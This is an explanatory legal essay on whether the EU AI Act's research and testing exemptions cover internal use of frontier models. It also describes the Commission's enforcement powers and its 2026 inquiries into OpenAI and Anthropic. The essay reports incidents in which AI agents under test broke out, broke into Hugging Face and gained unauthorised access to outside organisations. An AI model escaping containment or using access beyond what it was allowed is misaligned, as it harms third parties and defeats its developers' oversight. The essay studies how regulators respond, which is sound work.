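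An unreleased model can still pose some systemic risks, because someone can steal it or people can lose control of it. The Code of Practice also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and AI laboratories have the most reason to use that ability. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no such provision, so lawyers have to work out from its exemptions and definitions whether it covers internal use.

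### The exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company built it and put it into service. The exemption can last for a model's whole life, but the word "sole" makes it narrow. A model doesn't qualify if a company trains it to study how language models store facts but also intends its engineers to use it to fix product code.

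Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can rely on this exemption even while it trains a model that it intends to sell. Pistillo notes that the exemption might cover every stage from early experiments to final safety training, or only some of them.

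Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, has a matching exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a model that the laboratory is still testing is not yet a general-purpose model, so the duties in Articles 53 and 55 do not apply to it.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, though its preamble distinguishes it from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until release or first use. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production.

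Pistillo takes two criteria from this, the scale and the purpose of the work. Training a small model with a hidden objective, to test whether auditors can find the objective, would be scientific research. Finding a way to use the laboratory's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The comparison is more useful for purpose than for scale. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a tonne would be for AI, and Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. The GDPR's preamble also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, without any limit on size. Purpose can be hard to determine too, since a discovery about how models learn may later be used in a product, but a company would struggle to claim a purely scientific purpose for a model it plans to sell. Article 2(8) is therefore the relevant exemption for the leading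 laboratories' best models.

### The case for covering internal use

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a provider puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". If the laboratory gives its engineers in Paris a coding assistant built on its larger model, it has put a system into service, even if no customer sees the assistant.

Pistillo gives two other grounds for applying the Act. The Act applies to deployers located in the EU, so it would apply to the Paris office even if the laboratory built the assistant in California. If only the Californian staff use the assistant but send its results to Paris, the Act could apply because people in the EU use the output.

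This does little for safety by itself, because a coding assistant is neither banned nor high-risk and its provider has hardly any duties. It matters more whether the model inside the assistant comes under Article 55, but models can't be "put into service". Pistillo addresses this with Recital 97, under which a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. Engineers can't do much with a model until it has an interface, tools and access to computers, so nearly all internal use involves a system. Putting the assistant into service would therefore also bring the model under the Act.

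Pistillo also argues that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would apply to an in-house tool with a narrow and fairly harmless model but not to one with the most capable model in the world. The contrast is smaller if the Act still covers the second tool as a system, but the duties on systemic risk would then not apply where the risk is greatest.

The table applies this reading to the laboratory.

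| What the laboratory does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Trains the larger model and tests it before anyone uses it for work | Exempt under Article 2(8) |
| Trains and uses a small model only to study hidden objectives | Exempt under Article 2(6) |
| Gives staff in Paris a coding assistant built on the larger model | The Act covers the assistant and the model |
| Lets only staff in California use the assistant, but sends its results to Paris | The Act arguably covers the assistant, because of where people use the output |
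| Keeps both the assistant and its results in California | Outside the Act |

### Objections to that reading

Pistillo's argument about models depends heavily on Recital 97, but a recital can help interpret a rule, not change it. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad reading of another recital, which seems to exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research and so goes further than Article 2(6). An opponent can use the same principle against Recital 97. A laboratory that gives a tool to its own engineers hasn't offered anything on a market, and Pistillo admits that the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" doesn't obviously include internal use. The best reply is that Recital 97 only clarifies how the definition applies in an unclear case, which a recital may properly do.

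Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A chatbot that answers staff questions about the canteen would be exempt. An assistant that writes much of the code for the next commercial model probably wouldn't be, although the company could argue that it isn't essential because its engineers used to work without it. The recital therefore most strongly supports applying the duties to the kind of internal use that worries safety researchers most.

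Location is a more practical obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how the words "in the Union" will be interpreted. A laboratory could keep its internal tools out of its European offices. Keeping out everything those tools produce would be harder, but an authority would also struggle to prove that a particular research result came from an internal system.

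Pistillo's reading is persuasive where European staff use a system regularly in their work. It helps much less with a model used only for testing, because Pistillo accepts that research and testing before any deployment are probably exempt.

### Duties across a model's whole life

The better argument for applying the Act to models still in testing is that some of its duties begin before release, and these would make little sense if the Act applied only afterwards. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. Companies also have to notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, sometimes before they finish training it. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life.

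These duties still have to fit with the exemptions. One solution is that the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the EU market, and that the Commission may then examine how the company handled the risks during development. Pistillo treats this as a separate question from internal deployment.

Oddly, under this solution a company could escape the duties by abandoning a model that caused damage during a test, but would have to answer for the test if it repaired the model and released it. If a company that abandoned its model still has others on the market, the Commission could examine its general safety procedures through those.

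The Code can't settle the question, because a voluntary code can't extend the law it is based on. But in practice it affects OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have signed it.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data sets. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models carried out the break-in, and that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the incident also affected customers in the EU.

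Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

OpenAI's incident happened days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

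### Whether an escape ends the exemption

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

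The comparison is a good reason to want oversight, but it doesn't show which provision allows it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes impact on the EU market, but whether a model has been placed on the market depends on whether the provider has made it available, not on its impact. The rule on output used in the EU is also hard to apply, because it covers systems, and Hugging Face's customers were affected by the agent's actions rather than using its output.

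The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company has left the simulated environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system meets the requirements. An accident doesn't fit that definition well, because neither company planned a test on its victims.

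Stanciuc cites a stronger argument from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument relies on Article 55's reference to development, so the Commission wouldn't have to claim that an escaped agent had been put on sale. But it would have to link the failure to a model that the company has placed, or later places, on the EU market. It would still have to answer Scannell's objection, because Article 2(8) excludes testing from the whole Act, including Article 55.

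Article 101, on fines for model providers, began to apply only on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's incident in July. EU law doesn't allow retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for the incident, even though the duties themselves had applied for almost a year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure, such as inadequate isolation of models under test, continued after 2 August.

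The precautionary principle could help a court choose between two plausible readings of the Act, but it can't remove an exemption that the legislators wrote into the text. If legislators want the Act to cover dangerous tests and internal use, the safest way is to add an explicit rule, as California did.

Companies remain subject to other laws in the meantime. Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with other applicable EU law. Bot Mutiny reports that in the United States, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

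### From questions to fines

The Commission's powers over model providers become more intrusive from one article to the next.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a company to hand over the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company so the two sides can try to clear up gaps without a formal demand.

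Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the company's information isn't enough to judge compliance. The Office may also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Commission's group of independent experts. In either case, it must consult the AI Board first. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

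Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that ignores a request. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The company may offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, has said that it may restrict a model's availability on the European market "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

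Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to laboratories with a turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take into account how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

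The dispute over testing matters less for the early steps of enforcement, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and the Commission can ask how they secure and evaluate those models regardless of what Article 2(8) covers. To impose a fine, the Commission has to prove that a specific duty applied at a specific time, so the dispute matters more at that stage.

The strongest orders are also poorly suited to an unreleased model, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its availability on the market. A laboratory could obey such an order and keep testing the model in California. An order to reduce the risk, for example by isolating the test environment better, would be more useful. But such an order requires an evaluation first, and the company would probably argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate an unreleased model.

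### The procedural regulation

The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a European Commission regulation in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission uses these powers. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can ask for access to the model's weights (its parameters) and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can demand all the access that the company's own employees have, or more.

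The company may not restrict this access in ways that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn which questions they ask and prepare the model for them. But the weights of a leading model are valuable, and if they leaked, the lack of logs could make the leak harder to investigate.

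Outside experts must be independent of the company. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at any contract with that company or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that make the models, so this check could exclude some of the best-qualified candidates. The company may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the company clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

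The Commission can use its powers to request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. This power is precautionary because the Commission can act before it has proved its case. It is more useful against a dangerous model that is about to go on sale than against one that has escaped from a test.

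Under the regulation, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine. The company can then ask to see the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions, but may not pass on confidential parts to the company. This lets them test the evidence without revealing rivals' secrets to the company.

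The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when the conduct ends. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the company gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change considerably.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the "simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

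On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

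Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The decision could come in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies". Stanciuc's article of 6 December gives no sign that the Commission had opened either case.

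Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach. It would still have to issue preliminary findings and hear the companies before imposing a fine, and a company that disagreed could go to court. A judgment would be the first authoritative answer on how far Article 2(8) protects a test that goes wrong.

If the companies offered to isolate their tests better, the Commission could also make those commitments binding under Article 93 and close the matter without deciding whether the Act applies to such tests. That might improve safety sooner than a long lawsuit, but other laboratories would still not know whether the Act covers theirs.

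### Staff and outside experts

The unit in charge of enforcement had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number of people working on AI safety across the whole Office at 40. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps the Commission.

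If the duties on systemic risk covered 15 companies, the most that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected, a unit of 36 would have 2.4 people per company. They have to read safety frameworks and model reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. A single thorough model evaluation can take weeks. The Office also has to supervise the AI systems that the 2026 amendment assigned to it. It can hire outside evaluators, but its own staff must still choose the tests and judge the results.

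The Office has too few staff to pursue every risk, so it must choose among them. In August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned against using staff only on cyberattacks and loss of control. She argued in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also consider fundamental rights and risks to society. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, elected her as one of its two chairs in November.

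Her concern is reasonable, since a less visible harm could affect far more people than the summer's breaches did. But the Office has good reasons to start with OpenAI and Anthropic: the incidents are recent, they affected real organisations, and weak containment could have worse consequences with a more capable model.

The Scientific Panel provides some of the expertise that the AI Office lacks. Its 60 independent experts warn the Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission can appoint panel members without an open call to evaluate a model. The rules that set up the panel, published on EUR-Lex, call for public declarations of interest. The panel also supports national authorities, so its members are not all available to the Office at any one time.

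Bot Mutiny reports that the panel told Virkkunen in October that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate. The experts also feared that many incidents go unreported, and said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

### Reliance on what companies disclose

Unreported incidents are a serious problem because the Office gets most of its information about laboratories from the laboratories themselves. The laboratories write the model reports, run most of the tests and answer the requests for information. They must also report serious incidents within fixed deadlines, but if Article 2(8) exempts testing, a laboratory may conclude that it doesn't have to report an accident in a test. The exemption would then limit what the Commission can find out as well as what it can punish.

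The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if officials have something to compare the answers with. An evaluation would give them their own evidence of what a model can do, but they would learn much less from it about what happened during a test months earlier, such as what the developers knew or how quickly they reacted. The Office needs the company's logs and internal messages to find that out.

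For the summer's incidents, the Office can also ask the organisations that were attacked, which have their own records. A dangerous test that affected no one outside the laboratory would leave no such records. The Office's best chance of hearing about such a test may be the whistleblower tool it has launched for people who work in AI companies.
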